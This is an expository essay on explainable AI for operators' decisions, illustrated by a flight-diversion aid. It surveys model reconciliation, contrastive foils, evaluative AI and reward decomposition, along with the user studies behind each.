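Suppose the crew's model of the diversion lacks three facts. A's runway is wet, which adds 4 points to A. The airline has a spare aircraft at B that could take the passengers onward, which removes 3 points from B. But the spare aircraft is grounded for repairs, which adds the 3 points back to B.

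| What the crew learn | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 45 | A |
| A's runway is wet | 47 | 45 | B |
| B has a spare aircraft | 43 | 42 | B |
| B has a spare aircraft, but it is grounded | 43 | 45 | A |
| All three facts | 47 | 45 | B |

Telling the crew that the runway is wet is enough, and the aid can leave out the other two facts.

The search for such an explanation uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding the best path. It starts from the human's model and tries corrections one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes. For each corrected model, a planner works out the best plan, and the search stops when no plan in that model is better than the system's own. To save time, the program first tries corrections that concern actions in the system's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the human.

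In the diversion, however, telling the crew about the spare aircraft is as short an explanation as telling them about the wet runway. It is also true, and it would make B look better by one point. But a crew who heard only that would accept the right airport while still believing A's runway was dry. If B then closed, they would turn back to A. If they learned instead that the spare aircraft was grounded, A would look better again. The definition counts only the number of corrections, so it ranks the two explanations equally, although any pilot would want to know about the wet runway. *Emerging Landscape*, a survey of explainable planning, reports that users attach different values to explanations that are equivalent in theory.

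The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) concludes that researchers still need to work out how to choose between meeting the operator's expectation and correcting it.

One partial answer is to require that an explanation be monotonic, meaning that it stays complete whatever further differences the human later discovers. In the diversion, this rules out the spare aircraft as an explanation and leaves the wet runway. The search for the shortest monotonic explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from the system's model and removing facts for as long as the plan remains the best one. Once it has found the largest set of facts it can safely remove, the remaining facts are the explanation.

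Monotonic explanations can be longer. Chakraborti and colleagues use the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A person who knows none of this will think tucking is a wasted step, and one correction, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to justify it. If the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again because it has no separate step for lowering. The monotonic explanation has two corrections, that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a lowered torso.

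The researchers also tested how many corrections the minimal explanations needed and how long they took to find. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the explanations needed only two or three corrections. In four logistics problems with five differences, they needed four or five. Search time rose steeply with the number of differences. On the block-stacking problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and from 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten. Computers are faster now, but a crew with four minutes would still need an aid that limits the comparison to a few differences.

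### What people did with the corrections

In the first experiment of a 2018 study by Chakraborti and colleagues, 22 people explained a robot's routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve could mark as much as they liked, and they mostly marked every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can evidently find such explanations on their own, but they may not choose them without a reason to be brief.

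In the second experiment, 27 people played the supervisor. They saw a route on their own map, which might be inaccurate, and had to judge whether the route was the best one or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 if they asked for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

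The experiment can't show whether participants would have refused a bad route. The researchers threatened a 400-point penalty for accepting a route that the robot could not follow, but they never showed participants such a route. The corrections were also always true. It was therefore reasonable for participants to grow more trusting, but their trust would have grown just as easily if they had stopped checking.

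The same experiment compared the two remedies. Participants asked for explanations less often when the route was already the best one on their map, but they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attributed this partly to the penalties, which encouraged caution, and partly to people being imperfect planners. Both methods assume that someone with the right facts will see which plan is best. This is easier for the crew, who need only compare 2,200 metres with 2,000, than for a supervisor looking at a maze of blocked corridors.

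A system can also make its plan closer to the one the operator expects and explain the remaining differences. Such compromise routes had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while the lowest-cost routes averaged 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections.

### Estimating what the operator believes

Model reconciliation, in its original form, assumes that the human's model is known. In practice somebody has to guess it, and the aid cannot directly detect whether the crew have heard about the rain. For the self-driving car, Kulkarni and colleagues built the human model from the majority answers of their 20 drivers to a short questionnaire, leaving out two questions that divided the drivers. This model describes a typical driver, who may differ from the passenger in the car.

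Watching operators doesn't solve the problem either because, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, people's past behaviour shows how they understand their own task, not what they believe about the system. A record of this crew's earlier diversions might show that they like long runways, but not what information they think the aid has about A.

If *k* facts in the operator's model are unknown to the system, that model has 2^*k* possible versions. In one of the book's search-and-rescue examples, four uncertain facts give 16 versions. A conformant explanation is a single set of corrections that makes the plan best in every version. The program only has to check the two extreme versions. The plan must work in the version where actions are hardest to carry out, and it must be the best plan in the version where they are easiest. The easiest version allows every rival plan that any other version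 allows, so if no rival is better there, none is better in any version.

The aid should therefore tell the crew about the wet runway whether or not they already know. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such repetition can annoy people and reduce their trust. Their alternative is a conditional explanation, in which the system asks what the person knows before deciding what to add. In their example, a robot asks its commander whether she knows that a path has collapsed. If she does, the robot's plan is already the best in every version of her model, so it adds nothing, even though she may be wrong about other things. The book acknowledges that this could count as lying by omission. For the crew, asking would do little to avoid repetition, since the question "Do you know that A's runway is wet?" tells them that it is.

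Operators can also reveal their expectations by asking questions. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), a user's question becomes an extra constraint on the planning problem, and the system replans with it. This method doesn't require guessing what the user believes, but it only works if the user notices something to ask about.

### When the system's model is missing or wrong

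Model reconciliation also needs a system's model to compare with the operator's. A planner has one, because somebody wrote down its actions, requirements and costs. A network that learned to recommend airports from past diversions may contain nothing corresponding to "A's runway is wet, so add 4 points". Engineers can build a simpler model that approximates the network's behaviour around one decision and explain the simpler model instead. But a fact that makes B best in the simpler model may not be why the network recommended B.

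Recent extensions handle more kinds of questions but still rely on explicit models. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies reconciliation to problems that combine discrete choices with continuous quantities, and to cases where no plan exists. In those cases, the method looks for the smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold. If the crew insisted on landing safely at A in the rain, that set would contain the 2,200 metres they need and the 2,000 metres they have. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) avoids modelling the human. Its nurse-scheduling program reports the penalties that an alternative would incur, but people wrote the rules and set the penalties by hand.

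A system with an explicit model can still be wrong about the world. Suppose A's runway is dry but a faulty sensor there reports rain. The aid recommends B and explains that A's runway is wet. In the crew's model, A rises from 43 to 47, as it would if the report were true, and they accept a bad recommendation they would otherwise have refused. The search can't reveal the error, because every correction it considers comes from the system's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues allow that a person might respond by correcting the robot instead, but their algorithms change only the human's model. For the crew to correct the aid, the message would have to include the source of the report, so that they could check it with the tower at A.

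## Which rejected options to show the operator

A crew who ask "Why B?" usually mean "Why B rather than A?", because A is the airport they were going to choose. A is the foil, the rejected option an operator has in mind when questioning the system's choice. A contrastive explanation explains why the system preferred its choice to a particular foil. Tim Miller found in a 2019 review of social science research that the explanations people ask for and give are mostly contrastive. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues draw on this review in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025). The foil reveals what the person asking expected, and it shortens the answer because the person explaining can leave out whatever the two options have in common.

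An answer about the wrong alternative can be true without answering the question. Suppose a third airport, C, is 150 nautical miles (30 minutes) away and has a 3,500-metre runway. The aid gives C 46 penalty points, between B's 45 and A's 47. If the aid replies that B is eight minutes closer than C, the crew learn nothing about A. Since A is closer still, the reply even sounds like an argument for A. A list of B's merits may not answer the question either. B has enough runway and the aircraft has enough fuel to get there, but as far as the crew know, the same is true of A.

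### Choosing the foil

Operators can name the foil themselves. This is the most reliable method, but it takes up some of the crew's four minutes, and the crew have no foil to name if the system offers the airport they expected.

The system can instead predict what the operator would have chosen. Buçinca and colleagues suggest basing the prediction on other people's decisions in similar cases, the operator's own past decisions or established guidelines. They cite research in which clinicians wanted a system to compare its suggestions with the existing standard of care. The prediction can be wrong, since a crew who had already heard about the rain might be thinking of C.

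The runner-up is the easiest foil to find because the system has already ranked the options. Many existing methods use the alternative closest to the model's choice, but Buçinca and colleagues object that people may see the problem quite differently from the model. In the diversion, the runner-up is C, which the crew never considered.

The system could also show the best option for each competing goal. A is best for landing soon and C is best for runway length, so the system would show A without having to guess what the crew expect. This method should suit operators who base their first choice on one goal. It would leave out an option that came second on every goal, even if the operator preferred it.

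A random alternative is mainly useful to researchers, who need something to compare the other methods with.

### An experiment with predicted foils

Buçinca and colleagues tested predicted foils in an online experiment. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the best of seven exercises for that person. Natalie, for example, was 62, retired and not very active. She wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and she liked indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates. Participants shown a predicted foil also read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. Others read what the researchers call a unilateral explanation, which described how pilates suited Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences without mentioning resistance training.

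To find the foil, the researchers gave each exercise *y* a score for each person *x*:

score(*x*, *y*) = *w* · *g*(*x*, *y*)

Here, *g* lists how well the exercise matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and *w* sets how much each match counts. The researchers estimated *w* twice, once from the choices of a specialist in exercise science and once from those of laypeople. The specialist's weights determined the correct exercise, and the laypeople's weights determined the foil, the incorrect exercise they were most likely to choose. The explanation covered only the points on which the two exercises differed.

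The researchers recruited 800 adults in the United States and analysed 628, after removing people who had answered carelessly or taken very long breaks. Each participant made five choices without help, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more without help. The researchers measured learning by the final five choices, adjusted for the first five. The conditions were the unilateral explanation, the predicted foil, a random foil, no AI, and a version in which participants chose first and the AI then explained why its suggestion was better than theirs.

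| Support | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Participant's own choice as foil | 43% | 59% |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

Participants learned significantly more from predicted foils than from unilateral explanations, but the gain was eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The advantage over random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The researchers note that even a random exercise met some of the person's needs, whereas a random medical treatment would be a much worse comparison. They also used one model of the average layperson, but laypeople's choices varied a lot, so foils fitted to each participant might have done better.

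The gain in learning did not come with a gain in accuracy. While they had the AI's help, participants were right 56% of the time with predicted foils, 57% with their own choices as foils and 58% with unilateral explanations. Those without AI were right 31% of the time. The AI itself was right in 10 of the 14 cases, or 71%, so anyone who always followed it would have been more accurate than the average participant.

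None of the explanations did much to help people tell good suggestions from bad. Judging by the averages, participants followed the AI in roughly 73% of the cases where it was right and 58% of the cases where it was wrong. In the cases where it was wrong, they chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without AI.

The way the researchers created the AI's errors partly explains this. To make the errors believable, they had the AI suggest the wrong answer that laypeople were most likely to give, and used the next most likely wrong answer as the foil. Participants therefore compared two wrong answers, and the foil was the less plausible one. A correct foil might have exposed the error, but the experiment didn't include one.

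Using the participant's own choice as the foil did not reduce reliance on wrong advice. In earlier research, people relied less on wrong advice if they decided before seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that this benefit disappeared because an explanation aimed at someone's own choice is especially persuasive. Participants in this group also felt less competent and less free to make their own choice than those who saw a foil before deciding.

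The experiment is good evidence that a well-chosen foil helps laypeople learn a task, at least in the short term. A crew that learned from each diversion might judge the next one better, but that won't help them reject a bad recommendation during the current one.

### What to say about a rejected option

Having chosen a foil, the system can give at least five kinds of fact about it. It can state the rule that excluded the option, the expected outcome for each goal, the margin by which the option lost, how uncertain these estimates are and what would make the option win. If the aid has the new report and recommends B, these are the facts for the other two airports:

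| Fact | Airport A | Airport C |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that excludes it | The runway is 200 metres too short when wet | None |
| Expected outcome | Landing in 12 minutes, running off the end of the runway | Landing in 30 minutes, with at least 1,300 metres to spare |
| Margin | 2 points behind B | 1 point behind B |
| Uncertainty | The runway may have dried since the report | The leak may get worse during the longer flight |
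| What would make it win | A dry runway | B closing |

The margin is the easiest of these to misread, because a two-point margin looks like a near tie even though A's runway is too short. Margins are useful for comparing safe options, such as B and C.

The expected outcomes let operators apply their own priorities. A crew who doubted that their brakes would work as well as the aid assumed could reasonably prefer C's longer runway, and they would see that choosing it adds eight minutes in the air. A single score would not show them this tradeoff.

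In *A Study on Justifications for Choices*, Nunes, Miles and colleagues (2012) looked at which facts people mention when they explain their own decisions. They asked people to choose one of five New York hotels for a holiday with a friend, and to convince the friend by justifying why they chose it and rejected the other four. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. One hundred people finished the questionnaire, 78 of them in Brazil.

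The answers fell into six types. Some people mentioned a single attribute that mattered more than anything else, usually price. Some said that an option failed a minimum requirement, and others said that another option was better in every way. The rest gave one main reason, listed several reasons on the same side, or weighed advantages against disadvantages.

People gave fuller explanations when the choice was harder to defend. Of the 18 who chose the cheapest hotel, 11 justified it by a single attribute. Of the 52 who chose the most popular hotel, 29 listed only its good points. Of the 19 who chose a similar hotel that cost five dollars more, 12 weighed its advantages against its disadvantages.

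Participants generally explained a rejection by comparing the rejected hotel with the one they had chosen. One hotel was worse than a second in almost every way that mattered to them, but people who had chosen a third did not give this as their reason for rejecting the first. They explained why the third was better. Nunes and colleagues therefore advise designers to compare each rejected option with the chosen one, mention only the decisive differences and group options that failed for the same reason. The aid would tell the crew that airport A's runway is too short when wet. If another nearby airport had the same problem, the aid would mention both in one sentence.

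The six types cover the rule that excludes an option and that option's expected outcomes. People occasionally mentioned margins. For example, 9 of the 19 people who had paid five dollars more called the difference insignificant. None of the six covers uncertainty or what would cause a rejected option to be chosen.

This is weak evidence that operators can do without those facts. The hotels' details were fixed, so participants had little to be uncertain about. Nunes and colleagues also assume that people want to receive the kinds of explanation they give. Someone persuading a friend has little reason to say what would change their own mind, but the friend might well want to know.

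Knowing what would make a rejected option win is most useful when the operator and the system make the same error, as when both use the old runway report and choose A. If the system predicts the crew's choice, the prediction will match its own choice, leaving no foil to explain. But the system can also say that B would be better if A's runway were wet, which gives the crew something specific to check. It doesn't need data about the rain to do this, because it only has to work out what its choice depends on. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Nunes and colleagues tested whether people act on such a statement.

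### Alternatives that flatter the choice

Almost any recommendation looks good next to a bad enough alternative. In the exercise experiment, this happened whenever the AI was wrong. A designer who wanted crews to accept more recommendations could get the same effect by always comparing the recommended airport with the worst one in range.

Showing the best option for each goal can also make the system's choice look better than it is. Nunes and colleagues cite research on extremeness aversion, people's tendency to avoid options that give up a lot of one quality to gain another. In their survey, 71 people chose one of two mid-range hotels and only 22 chose the cheapest or the most expensive, although the mid-range hotels may have been better value. If the aid displays all three airports, B is in the middle for both distance and runway length. That position alone could make B look like a sensible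 compromise to a crew who knew nothing about the rain, and it would make a bad option look just as sensible.

One safeguard is to include the rejected option the operator is most likely to prefer and admit what is better about it. Natalie's explanation, for example, included the point that resistance training might build more muscle. For the crew, the aid would show that A is ten minutes closer.

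### The case against recommending

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that contrastive explanations are still too one-sided. They give the evidence for the system's choice and against the alternatives. A crew could find out why the system chose B over A, but not what evidence favoured A or how A compared with C.

Miller imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have good judgement. Bluster announces an answer, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what the other person is planning and gives evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

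Miller uses the term "evaluative AI" for a system that behaves like Prudence. It may narrow down the options, but it doesn't have to recommend one. The operator chooses an option to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it or compares it with any other option. In Miller's example, a doctor must decide which of seven conditions a skin lesion is, and the system highlights three likely ones. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the display lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetrical shape, itchiness and recent change of colour).

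Miller gives two reasons for preferring this approach. It leaves people in control of which options they examine, and it fits how experts make decisions. Experts often start with a likely answer from experience and then look for evidence about it. A recommendation has them working out why the machine reached its answer instead of studying the patient. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every diagnosis did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If pilots are similar, the crew's early preference for A does no harm as long as they then test it.

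Even a system that recommends nothing can influence the decision through its shortlist. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) ranks displays by how strongly they push the user. It puts filtering out options at the same level as recommending one, above highlighting or simply displaying information. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo advise designers to be conservative about how assertive a display is, because forceful but misleading advice can greatly harm people's performance. If the aid removed A from the list because its runway was too short, the crew would still want to know about A. If it removed A because of a faulty rain sensor, it would have hidden the right answer.

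### Pilots with and without a suggestion

Long before Miller's proposal, *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared flight-planning software that suggested routes with software that didn't. Thirty airline pilots each used one of three versions to plan a way around storms in the same four cases. Ten had to sketch their own routes, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival times and best altitudes. This version resembled Prudence, although it gave the pilots figures instead of arguments. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case.

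The researchers counted how many pilots in each group of ten worked out routes in more than one general direction, such as north and south of a storm:

| Case | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The suggestion therefore didn't always stop pilots from exploring. In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, and nine of the ten in each group that could receive suggestions chose the computer's route. Only two of those who sketched their own route chose it, and six kept further from the storm. The pilots who sketched had to build their route one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the shorter route passed close to the storm. This led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the whole route on a national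 map and thought it looked fine.

In the third case, the automatic suggestion was poor. The computer treated the forecast as certain and routed the aircraft between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. One of the ten pilots who only sketched routes chose this one, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who received one automatically. Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that automatic suggestions caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That compares four pilots with one, and in groups of ten a difference that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

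The pilots' comments as they worked are more informative than the ratio. Nine of the ten who received the suggestion also worked out a route in another direction. Several rejected a western route solely because moderate turbulence was forecast in its last third. They then accepted the computer's route without considering how uncertain the forecast was for the storms beside it. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. These pilots judged the alternative more strictly than the suggestion. A display that gave the same facts about both routes, including how uncertain the forecast was, might have helped.

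Planning without suggestions had its own disadvantages. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who only sketched went south into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. 19 of the 20 other pilots went north. In the third case, one pilot who only sketched went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the better route required.

Giving pilots more data would not have solved this. Three of the pilots who only sketched in the second case never opened the available wind display. In the third case, some pilots planned the start of the flight from the forecast weather when they needed the current weather, apparently without realising which map was on the screen. Layton and colleagues expect such oversights to become more common as displays offer more data.

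The fourth case had no clear right answer. Going north saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was slowly moving north. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, mostly for extra safety. They were only weighing the risk differently from the others, but a computer that ranked the routes by fuel alone would have scored their choice as a mistake.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) reports on 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, together with the 30 pilots. It concludes that an early suggestion can affect how people assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

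### Time and effort

Buçinca and colleagues mention some newer studies that bear on evaluative AI. In one, users revised their own hypotheses and saw how the evidence fitted them. They seemed not to mind this, although people usually dislike being critiqued after making a decision. In another, people checking facts with a language model relied less on its wrong answers when they saw evidence both for and against a claim. That supports Miller's idea of giving evidence on both sides, but not necessarily the idea of withholding the answer.

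Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that evaluative AI will probably take more effort and be less popular with users. The approach is meant for important, infrequent decisions with time to explore the options. The diversion is important and infrequent, but the crew have only four minutes to decide. In the flight-planning experiment, two of the pilots who only sketched each made six attempts at a route in the third case.

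Withholding the answer also gives up more when the system is much better than the operator. In the exercise experiment, participants were right 31% of the time without the AI and about 56% with it, even though they followed many of its errors. An evaluative system would have to recover most of that gain through evidence alone, and the gain grows as AI systems improve.

Layton and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the computer finds the best route in each general direction and the pilot chooses among them. They warn that pilots might then overlook a better route that the computer had missed, or fail to notice that one of its routes was poor. Under this compromise, the crew would see A and B side by side, with the flying time, spare runway and age of the weather report for each, which they could read in well under four minutes.

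## Computing why an option was rejected

To answer "Why B rather than A?", the aid has to work out what counted against A. It can compare the two airports goal by goal, look for the way to improve on a single goal with the least loss on the others, or search through reasons that a programmer wrote in advance. These approaches require very different things of the system, and a system that learned its behaviour often can't provide them.

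### Comparing the options goal by goal

Many learned systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. The program usually learns a value for each action and chooses the action with the highest value. An action's value is the total reward expected from taking it now and continuing as usual afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The values show how strongly the system prefers one action to another, but not why, because training combines safety, delay and every other factor into one number for each action.

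Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the goals apart. The designers first divide the reward into types that people understand. The system then learns a separate value for each type and adds the values up to make its choice:

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ_c Q_c(*s*, *a*)

Here, *s* is the situation, *a* is an action and Q_c is the expected reward of type *c*. To explain why the system prefers action *a* to the foil *b*, a program subtracts one set of values from the other:

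Δ_c = Q_c(*s*, *a*) − Q_c(*s*, *b*)

A positive difference is an advantage of the chosen action, and a negative one is a disadvantage.

Suppose the diversion aid assigns penalty points based on landing safety, medical care (B is near a large hospital), delay and fuel. Penalties are negative rewards, so fewer points are better. The aid chooses B because the newer weather report adds 4 points to A for a wet runway. If the aid had only the old report, A wouldn't get those points and the aid would choose A.

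| Goal | Newer report: B's advantage over A | Old report: A's advantage over B |
|---|---|---|
| Landing safety | +4 | 0 |
| Medical care | +2 | −2 |
| Delay | −3 | +3 |
| Fuel | −1 | +1 |
| Total | +2 | +2 |

Four goals are easy to take in, but a system with a dozen would produce a long list. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If *d* is the sum of the disadvantages, the program looks for the smallest set *M* for which

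Σ_{c in M} Δ_c > *d*

The program finds the set by adding advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds *d*, the sum of the disadvantages. When the aid recommends B, the disadvantages are 3 for delay and 1 for fuel, so *d* is 4. Landing safety contributes 4, which equals *d* but does not exceed it, so the program adds medical care. This brings the sum to 6, and the explanation includes both advantages.

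A second set, made up of disadvantages, is meant to show why each of those advantages was needed. The program drops the smallest advantage from the explanation and looks for the fewest disadvantages that outweigh the remaining ones. In the diversion, dropping medical care leaves advantages worth 4, and the disadvantages add up to 4, so no set of them can outweigh the remaining advantages. The definition doesn't cover such a tie, so an aid that used it would need an extra rule.

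Klein (1987) proposed a similar rule much earlier, in *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, for a program that would advise the operators of a large computer when its print queue was nearly full. In one example, the program ranks sending a file back to the user's disk above printing it on expensive paper. The disk scores 0.15 worse on how long the user waits, but 0.12 better on material cost and 0.08 better on clearing the queue. Neither gain alone outweighs the loss, so the program gives both as reasons. Compared with a slower, cheaper printer, the disk scores 0.10 worse on waiting time but 0.12 better on clearing the queue. That gain is enough to justify the choice, so the program leaves out a further gain of 0.05.

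Klein based the design partly on interviews with twelve computer operators at IBM, whose explanations also left out goals that didn't distinguish the options. When asked why waiting for a repair was better than installing a new printer, one operator laughed and answered, "cost!" The same operator mentioned speed when comparing two other options.

### What the shortest explanation leaves out

"Landing safety and medical care" correctly summarizes the aid's reasons for choosing B, but it names only the goals on which B does better and leaves out the fact that A's runway is wet. The crew believe the runway is dry, so they may simply think the aid got the safety score wrong. To correct their mistake, the aid would have to add the fact behind the score, as model reconciliation does.

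The omission is worse when the aid has only the old report and recommends A. A's 3-point advantage for delay alone outweighs its only disadvantage, 2 points for medical care, so the minimal explanation is that A involves less delay. Landing safety is left out because both runways seem long enough and the options score the same on it. The crew would get an accurate account of the aid's arithmetic but no warning that A's runway is too short. Designers could avoid this by always displaying certain goals, even when the options tie on them.

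### When the separate values are wrong

The explanation also depends on how the system learned its values. An earlier method trained each value independently, as if all later choices would serve that value's own goal. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried this method in a small grid world containing gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. In the square directly below the treasure, the program kept moving right into a wall instead of moving up to the treasure. The value for gold was calculated as if the program would collect some gold next, and the value for treasure as if the treasure would still be there afterwards. Moving up would have ended the game without that gold, so the program stayed against the wall until time ran out.

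In the diversion, a delay value trained this way would be based on the fastest possible flight to B, and a fuel value would be based on the most economical one. The explanation would then combine figures from two flights that can't both happen.

To prevent this, Juozapaitis and colleagues make every value assume the same later choices. After each step, the program moves Q_c(*s*, *a*) towards

*r*_c + γ Q_c(*s*′, *a*⁺)

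where *r*_c is the reward of type *c* just received, *s*′ is the new situation and γ makes later rewards count for less. The action *a*⁺ is the one with the highest *total* value in the new situation. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that the separate values become correct if the program stores them in a table and tries every action in every situation often enough. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, which larger problems require, although in the grid world the networks' values came very close to the true ones.

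Correct values can still be hard to interpret if the reward types aren't what people expect. In a simulated moon landing, the designers had added small rewards during training for being upright, slowing down and getting closer to the landing pad. The explanations showed that these rewards determined almost every decision, even close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most. That would be useful for an engineer to know, but a pilot who asked why the engine had fired would get an answer about rewards added to help with training.

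### What people learned from reward bars

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested reward decomposition on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never studied computer science or AI. Participants watched a trained program play a simple war game. At each of 14 decisions, the program's tank had to attack one of four objects, such as an enemy fort or a friendly city. Participants predicted the target and gave their reasons before seeing the program's choice.

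One group saw no explanation. Another saw reward bars, which showed how much of each of six types of reward the program predicted for each possible target. A third saw saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of the game that most affected those predictions, and a fourth saw both. At the end, everyone described how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). In the pooled groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.01). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.09).

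The most relevant result for operators is that reward bars, which show the program's own estimates, can expose errors in those estimates. The program predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. It had learned its values while still making occasional random moves, some of which hit friendly targets, and the values still reflected those moves after training ended. Only eight participants described this flaw. All eight had seen reward bars, but most people who saw the bars missed it.

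The prediction results were much less encouraging. No group got better at predicting over the 14 decisions, and the most helpful explanation varied from one decision to the next. Both groups with reward bars did better at the three decisions that involved an enemy tank. Many other participants expected the program to destroy the tank and protect its allies, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. At another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong, possibly because the choice depended on the program's own health, which had no bar. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. One person without explanations correctly predicted an attack on the weakest enemy, while someone with both tried to combine several factors and got it wrong.

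People who saw reward bars also reported more mental effort than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each of the others. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The diversion crew have half as long and must also fly the aircraft. A minimal explanation would be quicker to read, but this experiment tested only the full set of bars. It also asked people to understand the program and predict its behavior, so it doesn't show whether they would have refused its bad choices.

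### Solving the problem again for each goal

Reward bars compare two options that somebody has already picked. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, also find the options worth comparing. Their method is for a planner with an explicit model. In their main example, a robot crosses a building and tries to be quick, avoid collisions and stay out of private areas. It chooses the plan with the lowest weighted cost:

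*C* = Σ_i *k*_i *q*_i

Here, *q*_i is a quantity such as travel time or the expected number of collisions, and the weight *k*_i sets how much each unit of it counts.

To explain the plan, the program takes one goal at a time and looks for the best plan that improves it. If the chosen plan takes 10 minutes, for example, the program might look for one that takes at most eight. It solves the original problem again with the added constraint

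*q*_i ≤ θ_i

where θ_i is the target for that goal. It also reduces the weight on travel time, since the constraint now takes care of it. The result is the cheapest way, in terms of the other goals, to save at least two minutes.

The program then fills in a sentence that gives the improvement, the alternative plan that achieves it, what would get worse, and the robot's judgement that the gain doesn't justify the loss. For example, the output might be that another route is five minutes shorter but has 0.4 more expected collisions. If no plan can improve on a goal, the program reports that the chosen plan is the best for that goal.

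If the target improvement is too small, the program may find an almost identical plan that saves only two seconds, and if it is too large, there may be no plan that meets it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore allow the alternative to miss the target, at a penalty, as long as it still improves on the chosen plan. They let the designer choose the target and the penalty.

Suppose the diversion aid works like this and measures landing safety by the length of spare runway. With the newer report, it chooses B. When it looks for a faster option, it finds A, where the crew could land 10 minutes sooner but the runway is 200 metres too short. When it looks for more spare runway, it finds C, which has 500 metres more than B but is 8 minutes further away. These comparisons are much more useful to the crew than a lead of 4 points, because they give the lengths and times.

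They would also help somewhat if the aid had only the old report. It would choose A and explain that B has 1,000 metres more spare runway but takes 10 minutes longer. The aid still wouldn't account for the rain, but the crew would be thinking about runway length and might call the tower. This benefit depends on how the designers measure safety. If they count only the metres by which a runway is too short, A and B both score zero on the old report. The aid would then tell the crew that nothing could improve landing safety, which is worse than not mentioning safety at all.

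### Spotting a plan that serves the wrong priorities

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people notice that a robot's priorities differ from their own. They recruited 106 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and removed seven whose answers suggested they had misunderstood the task. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for every second of travel, and judged whether each of the robot's three delivery routes was the best available at those prices. In about half the cases it was, and in the rest the robot had planned its route using different prices.

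All 99 remaining participants saw the route on a map with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty of them also saw one to three alternatives, with the gains and losses of each.

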